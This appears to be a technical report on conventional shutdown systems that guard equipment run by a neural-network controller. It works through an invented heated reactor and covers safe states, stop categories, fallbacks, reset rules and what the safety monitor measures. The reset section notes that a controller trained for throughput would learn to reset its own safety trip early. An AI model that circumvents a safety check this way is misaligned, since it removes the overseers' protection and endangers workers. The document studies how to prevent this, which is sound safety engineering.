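# Safety shutdown systems for AI-controlled equipment: safe states, trigger boundaries and margins

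## The AI controller, the equipment it runs and the separate safety system

A safety shutdown system is a set of sensors, logic and actuators that puts a machine or plant into a safe condition when a measured quantity reaches a limit that engineers set in advance. Boilers, presses and refineries have long had such systems, and their designers keep them separate from the ordinary controls that run the equipment. Some ordinary controls now include an AI controller, meaning one that learned its behaviour from data or trial and error instead of following a programmer's rules. A conventional shutdown system can also protect people if such a controller runs the equipment dangerously.

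A separate safety system is attractive because it could shorten the proof of safety. Nobody has a general method for showing that a learned controller will behave acceptably in every situation. The claim is that if a separate system stops every dangerous excursion of the equipment, whatever the cause, engineers need to prove things only about the equipment and that system, not about the controller. This depends on the choice of safe condition, what the sensors measure, where the limit lies and how fast the last valve closes, and a mistake in any one of these is enough to make the claim false.

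### A heated reactor

The example throughout is an invented plant. A stirred steel vessel holds two cubic metres of a liquid mixture that reacts when warm. Hot oil flows through a jacket around the vessel, and a single heating valve controls the flow. The AI controller is a neural network trained on two years of plant records and then in a simulator. Every second it reads eight measurements (temperatures, pressure, flows, stirrer speed) and sends the valve a new setting between 0 and 100 per cent open. Its task is to finish each batch quickly and with little waste.

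A normal batch runs near 160 °C and stays below 170 °C. The mixture is stable up to 200 °C. Above that, a second reaction starts, which produces gas and its own heat. Shutting off the oil then no longer stops the temperature from rising, and the vessel may burst.

The separate safety system is small, with its own temperature sensor in the vessel, its own logic unit and its own means of closing the heating valve. Compressed air holds the valve open against a spring. The logic unit can vent the air, and the spring then closes the valve whatever opening the AI controller commands. The AI controller cannot write to the logic unit or change its settings. However, the two systems share the valve body, which affects how independent they are. For now, this report treats a closed heating valve as the safe state, though choosing a safe state takes more care than that.

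### The terms of IEC 61508

The names for these parts come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) general standard for functional safety. The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reproduce the standard's main definitions in a joint technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which engineers usually call TR 5469.

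The equipment under control, or EUC, is the machinery or plant that does the job and, in the cases covered here, can hurt someone. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, calls the official definition "somewhat unhelpful", and it does cover almost any device. A note to the definition is more useful because it separates the control system from the equipment. In the reactor, the vessel, jacket, oil circuit and heating valve are the EUC. The EUC control system takes signals from the process or an operator and produces signals that make the equipment run as intended. A neural network fits that description as well as a thermostat does, so the reactor's network is part of the control system.

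Ladkin points out that a control system may or may not count as a safety-related system. The choice matters greatly for an AI controller, because if the plant's engineers claimed that the network helps keep the vessel from bursting, they would have to provide the evidence that IEC 61508 requires for any system with a safety function. In this arrangement, they treat the network as a source of hazards, make no safety claim for it, and assign the safety function to a separate system.

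The purpose of a safety function, in IEC's definition, is "to achieve or maintain a safe state for the EUC" (equipment under control), and each safety function addresses one particular hazardous event. For example, "Close the heating valve before the mixture reaches 200 °C" is a safety function against a burst from overheating. A leaking flange would need a separate function. A safety-related system ("safety system" for short) performs one or more safety functions with the dependability they require. Most are electrical, electronic or programmable electronic (E/E/PE) systems. The term covers relays and other electromechanical devices, solid-state circuits without a program, and computer-based devices such as programmable logic controllers, the rugged industrial computers that run much factory equipment.

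IEC measures success by risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and defines safety as the absence of risk beyond what is tolerable. Ladkin, writing about the first edition, thought this was muddled. He gives the example of a cyclist who is certain to scratch himself at some point and may also be killed by a car. The probability of some harm is then 1, but it is unclear whether to combine it with the severity of the scratch or of the death, and neither choice gives a sensible answer. This is a reasonable objection to the general definition, but tying each safety function to one hazardous event partly answers it, because a specific event, such as a vessel bursting, has its own probability and severity.

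IEC has also corrected some of the wording. Ladkin quotes an older definition of a hazardous event as a situation that results in harm, while the 2010 text defines it as an event that may result in harm. The change matters for shutdown systems because, under the older definition, an overheating that the safety system stopped before it caused harm would not have counted as a hazardous event.

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety systems working correctly. According to ISO/IEC, IEC 61508 recognises this order of preference: designing out the hazard, then adding guards and protective devices, then informing users. Shutdown systems belong to the second step. Limiting the temperature of the reactor's oil supply is an example of the first. If the oil could never exceed 190 °C, heating alone could not take the mixture to 200 °C, and the case for the shutdown function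 would be much weaker. An engineer who can afford the cooler oil supply should probably choose it before debating the safety of neural networks.

### Why nobody can fully specify or test a learned controller

For a conventional controller, an engineer writes down what it must do and a programmer turns each requirement into rules. An AI controller is trained instead, and *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes the usual steps. People collect and prepare data with a specification in mind, and a training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit. The developers then validate and test the model before running it on live inputs, and retrain it when its performance slips. The paper lists "indirect implementation of specification" among the difficulties of this approach. The reactor's network, for example, has no line of code that closes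 the valve to 20 per cent at 165 °C. Its developers represented the aim of staying below 170 °C as a penalty on hot batches during training, which produced a large table of numbers that scored well.

ISO/IEC warn that a model is wrong where its training data lacked important cases, and that common cases can bias it against rare ones that are just as real. If a supplier changes a catalyst, for example, the mixture may give off more heat at 160 °C than it ever did in the two years of records. The network may keep heating it as before, without any fault in the network itself.

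Testing gives only limited assurance about a trained network. If each of the reactor's eight measurements has only 100 distinguishable values, there are 10<sup>16</sup> combinations, and a simulator that tried a million every second would need more than 300 years to test them all. This count leaves out the order in which readings arrive, which also matters in a plant that heats and cools slowly. Conventional software also has too many inputs to test one by one, but its written rules let an engineer generalize from a few tests to a whole range. If the rule is "above 185, close", then 186 and 196 take the same branch. A trained network has no explicit branches that would support this reasoning.

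Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, call it arguably impossible to guarantee that a trained system will generalise well to operating conditions it has not met, because training is probabilistic and trained systems are often non-deterministic or appear so in a complex environment. The probabilistic nature of training seems less important than the gap between the training data and the conditions the system meets in service. A network with frozen parameters can return the same output every time for the same input and still return a bad output for an input that no one tried. The problem gets worse if the controller continues to learn in service, because its behaviour then drifts away from what the engineers tested.

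How far this applies depends on the type of AI. Where a known physical relation links inputs to outputs, ISO/IEC accept that a model can be transparent and complete enough to satisfy functional safety requirements. A straight line fitted to valve opening and oil flow would be such a model. The reactor's network is not, and the larger and more general a learned controller is, the less likely it is to meet this standard.

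### From sensor to valve

An ordinary safety system is deliberately simple by comparison. Myklebust and colleagues give the example of a pressure vessel. Instruments measure the pressure, a programmable safety controller applies an if-then rule, and a shutdown valve closes. The process industries call this a safety instrumented system, and its three stages are the input elements, the logic solver and the final elements.

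In the reactor, a temperature probe sits in a steel pocket in the liquid and warms up a little later than the liquid does. A transmitter turns the probe's signal into an electric current, and the logic unit compares the current with a stored value. Once the reading crosses that value, the logic unit cuts the power to a small solenoid valve, which vents the compressed air so that the spring shuts the heating valve. Each step takes time, and the total from the crossing to the closed valve is the response time. The mixture may still be getting hotter during this period.

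This chain does not involve the neural network. The logic unit does not need a record of what the network commanded or a model of why. It has one input and one threshold, so a technician can check all of its behaviour in an afternoon by feeding it a slowly rising test signal. The main support for the claim that the equipment can be safe without a safe controller is that there is much less to examine in the logic unit than in the network.

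A demand is an occasion on which the safety system has to act. The AI controller can cause one by holding the valve open too long, but so can a broken transmitter in the ordinary controls or an operator who loads the wrong ingredient. A good safety function responds to the temperature, whatever the cause. However, a badly trained controller could cause many more demands than its predecessor did, so an AI controller still affects the safety case even when no one relies on it for safety.

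A spurious trip, a shutdown when nothing is wrong, also does harm, because it ruins a batch and makes operators distrust the system. Flehmig and colleagues address this problem in the refuelling of ships with compressed hydrogen. In their system, an emergency shutdown closes the manifold and tank valves and stops the pumps when hydrogen in the air reaches about 4 per cent, the concentration at which it can burn. Because a shutdown is costly and disruptive, they add a learned model that forecasts how a leak will spread, so that operators can step in earlier. The shutdown itself runs on a conventional logic solver and works regardless of what the model predicts. However, the model and the logic solver use the same sensor readings, whereas the reactor's safety system has its own sensor.

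### Two kinds of failure, and the integrity levels

Safety systems can also fail. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, Egawa and Mariani (2022) describe the standard chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as corrosion in the reactor's temperature probe. An error is a wrong value caused by the fault, such as a reading of 180 °C when the mixture is at 195 °C. A failure occurs when the safety function does not do its job and the valve stays open.

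Engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures come from causes such as wear, heat and vibration. A manufacturer with thousands of relays in service can estimate how often they stick, though not when a particular one will, and adding a second relay reduces the danger. Systematic failures have a definite cause and recur whenever the conditions for them recur. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documents can remove them. For example, if someone enters a threshold as 285 instead of 185, adding a second logic unit with the same error does not reduce the danger.

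According to ISO/IEC, the discipline first dealt with random failures, when safety functions consisted of hardware alone, and turned to systematic failures as software took over. An AI controller is an extreme case of that shift. When the reactor's network overheats the new catalyst, the cause lies in its training, and it will do the same with the next batch. This kind of failure has no equivalent of a relay's failure rate. One could count bad batches, but the count is a reliable guide only if future batches resemble past ones, and the new catalyst shows that they may not. This is a good reason to design the safety function without assumptions about how often or in what way the controller will fail.

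IEC 61508 grades the required dependability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. A level applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve, so a logic unit with "SIL 3" on its label does not by itself make a SIL 3 function. Engineers choose the level from an analysis of the hazards and risks, as Myklebust and colleagues describe, and then design the function to meet it. The level limits how often random failures may disable the function, and the numerical limits depend on how often the function is needed. The level also determines how strictly developers must work to prevent systematic failures.

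### Three uses of AI, and the state of the standards

ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists three ways AI can be used with safety functions. AI can be part of a safety function, as when a camera and a neural network detect a person near a saw and stop the blade. A safety function without AI can guard equipment that an AI controller runs, as in the reactor, and this is the case covered here. Engineers can also use AI to help design a safety function, for instance by searching old hazard analyses for conflicting assumptions.

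This difference is easy to miss because some designs that use AI inside a safety function also place a conventional component beside the network. Egawa and Mariani show several from the 2022 draft of TR 5469. In one, a supervisor restricts the network to a safe subset of its possible actions. In another, a detector switches from the network to a simpler back-up, which may be no more than a "fail-safe null action". The back-up design is close to a shutdown, but it tests whether the network's command is acceptable, whereas the reactor's guard measures the temperature of the mixture. The guard's measurement matters because a command that looks harmless can still overheat a mixture containing the wrong catalyst.

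ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives less help with the separate safety system than its scope suggests, because its overview of functional safety narrows the focus to AI within the safety-related system or in its development. It also sorts AI by usage level. Flehmig and colleagues explain the two ends of the scale. At level A1, an AI system makes automated decisions within a safety system. At level D, it is not part of a safety function and has no effect on one, because it is sufficiently segregated and its behaviour is sufficiently controlled. They place their hydrogen forecaster at level D, for which existing methods of risk reduction are enough. The forecaster is an easy case because it only advises people. The reactor's network moves the heating valve, and its mistakes can trigger the safety system, so one could not simply assume level D for it.

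A technical report contains advice and no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. A joint working group from ISO and IEC's committee on AI and IEC's committee on functional safety is writing it, according to the British Standards Institution's *New Work Item Proposal*. All three uses remain in its scope. The German standards institute's entry for the requirements part, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, describes the guard as a safety function on non-AI technology for "a system using AI technology", and states that the document is meant to be applied together with the existing functional safety standards. The catalogue entry for the examples part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, lists it as a committee draft whose comment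 period closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues also cite TS 22440 as a committee draft.

IEC 61508 is being revised. The current second edition is dated 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010). IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1 of the third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting. The 61508 Association, a British body whose members help to revise the standard, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The changes IEC lists include a clarification on artificial intelligence in the scope.

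An earlier draft of that scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, shows what the clarification may be. It divides software into technology classes. Flehmig and colleagues, describing the same classes in TR 5469, say that existing techniques are enough to develop and review class I, fall short for class II, and do not work for class III. The draft standard covers class I algorithms, and class II algorithms in combination with TS 22440. It makes no such provision for class III algorithms, which would most likely include large neural networks.

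That is a serious obstacle for a network inside a safety function, but much less of one for the reactor, where the software that has to meet the standard only compares one temperature with one number. Engineers could build that function to the 2010 edition without waiting for TS 22440, provided they can say which state of the reactor counts as safe and at what temperature the valve has to start closing.

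## What counts as a safe state

The reactor's safe state has to be a condition of the whole equipment, not just the closed heating valve used to represent it so far. If the valve closes with the mixture at 180 °C, the oil left in the jacket adds a little heat, but the vessel loses more through its walls than the main reaction gives off, and the mixture soon cools. If the valve closes at 205 °C, the second reaction keeps the temperature rising.

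The IEC defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC [equipment under control] when safety is achieved". This gives little detail, but a note to the definition in the 1997 final draft of the standard's vocabulary adds that the equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one. Some safe states also exist only while the equipment is continuously controlled, whether for a short time or indefinitely.

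Under a stricter definition that builds on that note, the equipment is in a safe state for a given hazardous event if its measured quantities are in the safe region, they will stay there while the shutdown action remains in force, and everything that action depends on (power, compressed air, coolant, a person) will last as long as the hazard does. For overheating in the reactor, the oil flow must be off and the mixture must be far enough below 200 °C that the oil left in the jacket cannot heat it to that temperature. Closing the valve is the shutdown action that produces this state.

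Standards also differ on what must be in a safe state. According to a glossary from Schneider Electric, which makes drives and industrial controls, IEC 61511-1 defines the safe state as a state of the process, while the related standard for electric drives, IEC 61800-5-2, defines it as a state of the drive system. IEC 61511-1 covers the process industries. A hoist motor that produces no torque can satisfy the drive standard while its load falls. An engineer who buys a drive with a certified safe state therefore still has to work out the safe state of the machine.

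### Stopped, switched off, or within limits

Equipment can be inside the safe region without being in a safe state. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, defines a normal operational envelope inside a larger safe region. The reactor's envelope ends at 170 °C and its safe region at 200 °C. A mixture at 195 °C with the heating valve wide open is still in the safe region but will soon leave it. A shutdown can succeed from only some points in the region, which limits where the trigger boundary can go.

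A stopped machine can still be dangerous. A raised load stores energy, a sealed vessel can hold pressure, and a stationary car can be in the path of a lorry.

Switching off the AI controller gives even less assurance of a safe state. Suppose the reactor's network has set the heating valve to 80 per cent open, and the mixture is warming by 2 °C a minute when someone disconnects the network at 170 °C. Many valve positioners hold their last setting when they lose the signal. If this one does, the oil keeps flowing and the mixture reaches 200 °C after another 15 minutes. Disconnection helps only if the engineers have decided what the valve does without a command and checked that this leads to a safe state.

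In some plants, disconnecting the network makes things worse. If the network also ran a cooling pump, disconnecting it might stop the cooling. A safety function should therefore act on the equipment itself, as the reactor's spring does, and the safety argument should not rely on the network's own on-off switch.

### Stopping with and without power

The machinery industry classifies stops by what happens to the power, using categories from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. As Schneider Electric describes them, a category 0 stop cuts power to the machine's actuators immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes and cuts it once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under power, but leaves the power on afterwards.

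A category 0 stop needs only a contactor that opens and friction or a spring-applied brake to absorb the motion. The spring that closes the reactor's heating valve works on the same principle. The contactor can weld shut, and the machine keeps moving for a while even after the power is cut. Schneider Electric warns users to keep people out of the zone of operation while an axis coasts to rest. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. It could then hit a fixture that the path avoided. Universal Robots still uses a category 0 stop when the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related controls develop a fault, presumably because this type of stop relies least on the controls.

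Category 1 avoids the swerve because the arm follows its path until it stands still. But the drives, their power supply and whatever commands the braking must all work until then. Schneider Electric describes the controlled part of such a stop as not safety-relevant, so the dependable part is the removal of power at the end. If an AI controller commands the braking, it may fail to brake. A timer in the safety system can still cut the power after a fixed delay, but with a delay of two seconds, a carriage moving at 1.5 metres a second could travel three metres at full speed before the power goes, and then coast. It is better to have a conventional drive control the braking, without letting the AI override it.

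In a category 2 stop, the drives and position control must keep working while the machine stands still, so a drive fault or a stray command can set it moving again. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, says that this stop must not be used to shut down in case of danger, only for changes of operating mode. That advice is sensible for a plain category 2 stop but too broad as a general rule. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* classes the company's own category 2 stops under functions from the drive standard, including safe stop 2, in which a safety-rated monitor checks that the axis stays still and reacts if it moves.

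DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says that cutting off the drive energy is the simplest way to prevent movement while someone reaches into a danger zone. It adds that this is often impossible, for example when a worker has to clear a fault or set up the machine while it runs.

### A simple controller as the fallback

Some equipment always needs some form of control. If the reactor's mixture solidified when cold and blocked the vent, permanently closing the heating valve would replace one hazard with another. The shutdown action could instead switch the reactor to a conventional temperature controller that holds the mixture at 120 °C.

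In *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer (2022) propose a design with an AI controller, a conventional fallback path and a safety switch that selects between them. They consider the fallback almost trivial to build in theory and think the difficult part is setting the switch. That seems right for the reactor. A fallback that works well when it takes over at 175 °C may be useless at 198 °C, and a switch that returns control to the AI too readily would let the two controllers alternate while the temperature swings.

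A fallback controller has to keep measuring, calculating and moving the valve for as long as the hazard lasts. It can fail because of a bad sensor, a loss of power or a fault in a computer it shares with the network. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), states that control functions fall within functional safety when safety depends on their continuous operation. After a switch-over, only the fallback keeps the mixture in the safe region, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the rest of the safety system. A controller left over from before the AI project may have no such evidence.

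Adelard doubts that a conventional fallback will usually be available, because if a conventional system could do the AI's job, the owner would have installed it in the first place. Any handover is therefore likely to be to a person. This argument is strong when the fallback has to do the whole job, but weaker when it only has to prevent harm. For example, a thermostat can hold a vessel at 120 °C, although this doesn't finish the batch.

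Schöning and colleagues also suggest an arrangement without an abrupt switch, in which a conventional controller runs the process and the AI controller adjusts that controller's output within fixed limits. If the conventional controller sets a valve to 40 per cent open, the AI controller might change that to anything from 35 to 45. The researchers argue that engineers can evaluate and test this design against functional safety requirements because the AI's influence has a known maximum. The limit makes dangerous excursions less likely, but it does not create a safe state. If the catalyst is wrong, 40 per cent may already be too much, so the reactor still needs its shutdown function.

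### Handing over to a person

Handing control to a person requires an alert operator who is present, a display that shows what is happening, working manual controls, and enough time. If the mixture is heating at 2 °C a minute and an alarm calls the operator at 185 °C, the operator has seven and a half minutes before the mixture reaches 200 °C. That is probably enough time to walk to a valve and close it, but not to find out why a neural network has been overheating the batch.

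Adelard distinguishes between noticing a possible error, confirming it, explaining it and bringing it under control. Each step takes time and experience. Adelard also points out that owners may introduce AI to raise throughput or to employ less skilled operators, which takes away the time and experience a handover needs. In highly autonomous systems that decide in real time, human oversight may consist only of reviewing logs afterwards.

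If a shutdown action only hands control to a person, nothing happens when that person does not respond. A safer design first puts the equipment into a condition that will hold for some minutes unattended, then calls the operator. If no one accepts control within a set time, the safety system takes further action automatically.

### Hard cases

An industrial press comes close to the ideal. Its ram closes on a die with enough force to crush a hand, but in many mechanical presses a power cut releases the clutch and lets a spring-applied brake stop the ram. The safe state still depends on the situation. A raised hydraulic ram may sink under its own weight after the pump stops, so it needs a locking valve or a mechanical prop. Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Machine Safety* that under the EU's machinery rules, loss of power must not create a hazardous situation. A falling ram would break that rule.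 If the ram has already caught someone's arm, stopping it holds the arm there, so the press also needs a controlled way to open.

An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by stopping. Its final safe state is on the ground, and someone or something must control it throughout level flight, descent and landing. The fuel on board limits how long level flight can serve as an intermediate safe state. In an exercise sheet from NTNU, students choose fail-safe principles for electronic flight controls, for a railway signal that must show red when the interlocking system finds a failure, and for a valve that closes when it loses its signal. The railway signal and the valve each have a default condition that protects people. Designers duplicate flight controls, which have no such default, so that the remaining channels keep working after a failure.

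A medical ventilator has two hazards that call for opposite actions: too much pressure can injure the lungs, and too little air deprives the patient of oxygen. Opening the breathing circuit to room air removes the excess pressure. A patient who can breathe unaided may then be safe for some time, but a paralysed patient will die unless someone soon starts squeezing a hand-operated bag. Whether the open circuit is a safe state therefore depends on the patient, and the pressure sensor alone may not show which kind of patient is connected. The shutdown needs to relieve the pressure, sound an alarm, deliver breaths at a fixed rate if the equipment still can, and have a person take over, in that order.

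The safe state for a car on a motorway is to be stationary and out of the traffic. To reach it, the car has to hold its lane, switch on the hazard lights, slow down, move across when there is a gap, and stop on the shoulder. Braking to a halt in the fast lane would leave it in one of the most dangerous places to stop, although in a car park braking at once would be enough. Adelard's doubt about conventional fallbacks applies fully on the motorway, because a controller that changes lanes has to recognise other vehicles, and that is largely what the learned part of the car does. A simple fallback can brake in its lane, which avoids a collision ahead but risks one from behind. The claim that a separate conventional system can make the equipment safe is therefore much weaker for this car than for the chemical vessel.

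In a nuclear reactor, inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. This decay heat is roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full power immediately after shutdown and about half a per cent a day later. In a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power, that is about 200 megawatts falling to about 15. The fuel needs cooling for a long time, so "rods in" is only an intermediate state. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but they melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. The shutdown failed the third condition in the definition, that everything it depends on must last as long as the hazard.

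Offshore oil and gas platforms shut down in stages. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a process shutdown that stops rotating equipment and closes valves but leaves the electricity on. An emergency shutdown then cuts the main power, starts an emergency generator and disconnects non-essential systems. In the most severe events, a delayed step also disconnects the battery-backed supplies, so that no electrical equipment can ignite escaping gas. Each higher level triggers the levels below it. A platform that cut all power at the first pressure alarm would lose systems that its crew might still need.

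### De-energise to trip

The reactor's heating valve closes when its solenoid loses power, a design called de-energise-to-trip. Its advantage is that a broken wire, a blown fuse, a dead logic unit or a burst air line also closes the valve. Lundteigen describes the same practice in process plants, where the command to a shutdown valve is often an "off" signal. The machinery rules similarly require a machine with wireless controls to stop automatically when it no longer receives the correct signal.

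A system that trips when it loses power will also trip spuriously whenever the supply dips. This design cannot work for shutdown actions that have to start something, such as a fire pump, an emergency generator or a cooling pump. These need an energise-to-trip circuit, which can stay broken for months without anyone noticing. The circuit therefore needs continuous checks on its wiring, as well as a protected source of energy.

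De-energising also protects only against failures the designer anticipated. A heating valve with deposits on its seat may stay open even if the air escapes promptly. IEC left "fail safe" out of the 1997 draft of its general standard, reasoning that the concept suits simple systems with well-defined failure modes and that the standard covers far more complex ones. The concept is still useful for the reactor's single solenoid and spring, as long as nobody takes the label as proof that the valve will close.

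### Latching, reset and restart

Suppose the logic unit closes the heating valve at 185 °C and releases it at 184 °C. The network's commands have not changed, so it heats the mixture back to 185 °C and the cycle repeats. The safety system is now acting as a crude thermostat, and every cycle is a new demand on it and another chance for the valve to stick.

Latching prevents this by keeping the valve closed after a trip until someone resets the logic unit, even if the temperature has fallen. The latch must also hold through a power failure, so the unit should start up in the tripped condition. The trade magazine Control Design gives a similar rule for category 0 stops under the American machinery standard NFPA 79, which requires relays that do not retain their state and a reset to the initial state.

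A reset should only give permission to run. Restarting the heating should take a separate command, because the machinery rules that Lundteigen summarises forbid unexpected starts. Before resetting the reactor, a person should know why it tripped, see normal readings on working sensors, confirm that the valve closed, and check how far the interrupted batch has reacted. Adelard distinguishes between controlling an error and correcting it. The trip only controls the error, because it stops the harm but leaves the fault that caused it in the system. If the developers retrain the network to remove the fault, they have to repeat the tests, because retraining can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the repair.

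The AI controller should not be able to reset the trip. It may have caused the overheating, and if it acted on a bad reading before the trip, it can do so again afterwards. The reactor's network scored well in the simulator by finishing batches quickly. If a reset had been among its available actions, training would have favoured resetting early, without any intention on the network's part, because a tripped reactor finishes no batches. A reset line would also let the network influence the safety function, so the engineers would have to include the network in the safety case. Automatic resets are acceptable for some minor hazards, but the safety system should perform them using a fixed rule.

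Even after a proper reset, the AI controller may not be fit to take over at once. Conventional controllers have the same problem if they use an integrator, a running total of the difference between the target and the measured value. While the safety system holds the valve closed, the total keeps growing. With a gain of 0.1 percentage points of valve opening per degree per minute, a reactor that sits 40 °C below its target for 30 minutes builds up 120 percentage points, more than the valve's whole range. On reconnection, the controller would open the valve fully and keep it open well after the mixture had warmed up. Engineers prevent this effect, called integrator wind-up, by freezing the total during the trip or by feeding the controller the true valve position so that its output matches that position.

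A neural network can have the same problem in a less visible form. If it keeps an internal memory of recent readings and commands, that memory now covers half an hour in which its commands had no effect, a situation that may be unlike anything in its training data. The remedy is to send the network a trip signal, clear its memory and run it on live readings for a while with its output disconnected. Lundteigen notes that process shutdown systems usually send a command to the ordinary control system as well, although this command is not counted towards the safety function's performance. The same connection could carry the trip signal to the network. A conventional start-up sequence can then bring the mixture back to normal conditions, after which the network can take over from the valve's actual position, with a limit on how fast it may move the valve.

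A controller that learns in service must also not learn from the trip. Its records for that half hour would pair a command of 100 per cent heating with a falling temperature, so it could learn that opening the valve cools the vessel.

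## What the safety system measures: the behaviour vector

The reactor's logic unit determines whether to close the heating valve solely from a few electrical signals sent by instruments on the vessel. It has no information about the AI controller's mistakes, so the engineers' choice of instruments determines which dangerous excursions the safety system can stop.

The behaviour vector is the ordered list of numbers that the safety system uses to determine what the equipment is doing. These numbers are measured quantities and, where needed, their rates of change. The list can contain a single number, such as a temperature.

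Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, explains how rates fit into such a list. He distinguishes the state of a controlled object from its behaviour, which is how that state changes. A controller can capture behaviour in history variables. It calculates a rate from recent measurements and stores it with them as part of the state. A first derivative gives a rate and a second derivative gives an acceleration. "State" then includes behaviour, and the controller's specification determines which history variables it needs. Ladkin is writing about controllers, but the method suits a safety system equally well, with the hazardous event rather than the control task determining what goes in the list.

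### A vector for the reactor

A reasonable vector for the reactor has four entries: the temperature of the mixture, its rate of rise, the pressure in the vessel and the position of the heating valve. In a normal batch it might read 160 °C, 0 °C per minute, 2 bar and 30 per cent open. In a batch the network is overheating, it might read 182 °C, 2 °C per minute, 2.3 bar and 80 per cent open.

Temperature is the obvious entry in the behaviour vector because the danger point, 200 °C, is a temperature. But temperature alone does not show how much time remains before the mixture reaches that point. A mixture at 185 °C reaches 200 °C in seven and a half minutes if it is warming by 2 °C a minute, and in two and a half minutes at 6 °C a minute. If it is cooling after a trip, it will not reach 200 °C at all.

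The logic unit has to calculate the rate of rise, for example by subtracting the temperature a minute ago from the current temperature. A shorter interval gives a more current figure but a much noisier one. At 2 °C a minute, the mixture warms by only about 0.03 °C in a second, which the normal noise of an industrial transmitter can easily hide. The one-minute figure is steadier, but it is an average over the past minute, so it lags when the heating accelerates.

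Measuring pressure is useful because the second reaction produces gas. It also detects a blocked vent, which can endanger the vessel even when the temperature is normal.

Unlike the other measurements, valve position is never dangerous in itself, but it shows whether more heat is coming. If the temperature keeps rising with the valve shut, the heat is coming from the mixture, and the shutdown action can no longer help. The sensor should be on the valve stem, because the controller's output signal shows only what the network commanded.

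Each entry makes the safety system more complex. The original function had one input and one threshold, which a technician could check in an afternoon. The four-entry vector needs three instruments, a calculation and a rule for combining the results, and each of these can fail or cause a spurious trip. A designer should add a quantity only when the safety system would otherwise miss a dangerous path.

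### The coverage condition

A safety system can work only if every dangerous behaviour of the equipment shows in the vector before the safe point, which is the last value on the vector's path that still lies in the safe region. This requirement, called the coverage condition, is strict. Suppose two states of the plant produce exactly the same vector over the whole period that the logic unit remembers, but one leads to a burst and the other is an ordinary batch. No trigger boundary can separate them, so the system trips on both or on neither, even with a faster valve or a better logic unit.

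The vector does not have to reveal the cause, since the same trip stops an overheating whoever or whatever brought it about. What engineers have to check is each route to the hazardous event. For a burst vessel, part of that check might look like this:

| What goes wrong | Where it first shows | Before the safe point? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI controller holds the valve open | Temperature and rate of rise | Yes |
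| A new catalyst gives off extra heat | Rate of rise for a given valve position | Yes, if the extra heat is moderate |
| The vent blocks during a normal batch | Pressure | Yes |
| The stirrer stops | Pressure, once gas forms at the wall | No |

The stirrer is the difficult case. Without stirring, the liquid against the heated wall approaches the oil temperature, which can exceed 200 °C, while the probe in the middle of the vessel still reads 165 °C. The second reaction starts in that thin layer. Pressure does rise eventually, but by then the reaction that the shutdown was meant to prevent is already producing gas.

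So the four-entry vector fails the coverage condition for this path. A speed sensor on the stirrer motor would help, unless the shaft breaks below the sensor and the motor spins freely. Motor power is a better choice, because it falls both when the motor stops and when the paddles no longer push against liquid. The engineers could use that one measurement to make loss of stirring a separate safety function. The AI controller already reads the stirrer speed, but this does not count towards coverage, because the safety argument includes no claim about what the network does with its inputs.

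Meeting the condition requires knowledge of the chemistry and the vessel, but not of the network's internal workings. Experience with a plant shows only what happened under the old controller, and a learned controller may use the same equipment differently, for example by pulsing the valve in a way that no operator ever tried. The hazard analysis therefore has to consider everything the actuators can do to the equipment, including things they have never done before.

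### Watching the equipment, the commands or the network

Sensors on the equipment are one way to detect trouble. A monitor could also read the controller's commands, or look inside the network itself.

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a paper for the European safety and reliability conference ESREL, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) distinguish between monitoring an AI's outputs and monitoring the state of the system it controls. They argue that many systems change slowly enough for a monitor to see the AI's effect before deciding whether to intervene. This gives the AI the most freedom, because the intervention comes at the last possible moment. A monitor on the outputs discards any command that breaks its rules, even one better than a conventional algorithm would have produced, which limits how clever the AI can usefully be.

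Measurements of the equipment warn later than the other two. The delay hardly matters in the reactor, because the mixture takes many minutes to heat from its normal range to 200 °C. Equipment measurements are the simplest of the three to set up, often needing only an instrument and a threshold, and they can detect a problem whatever its cause. However, they miss anything the instruments do not cover, as with the stirrer.

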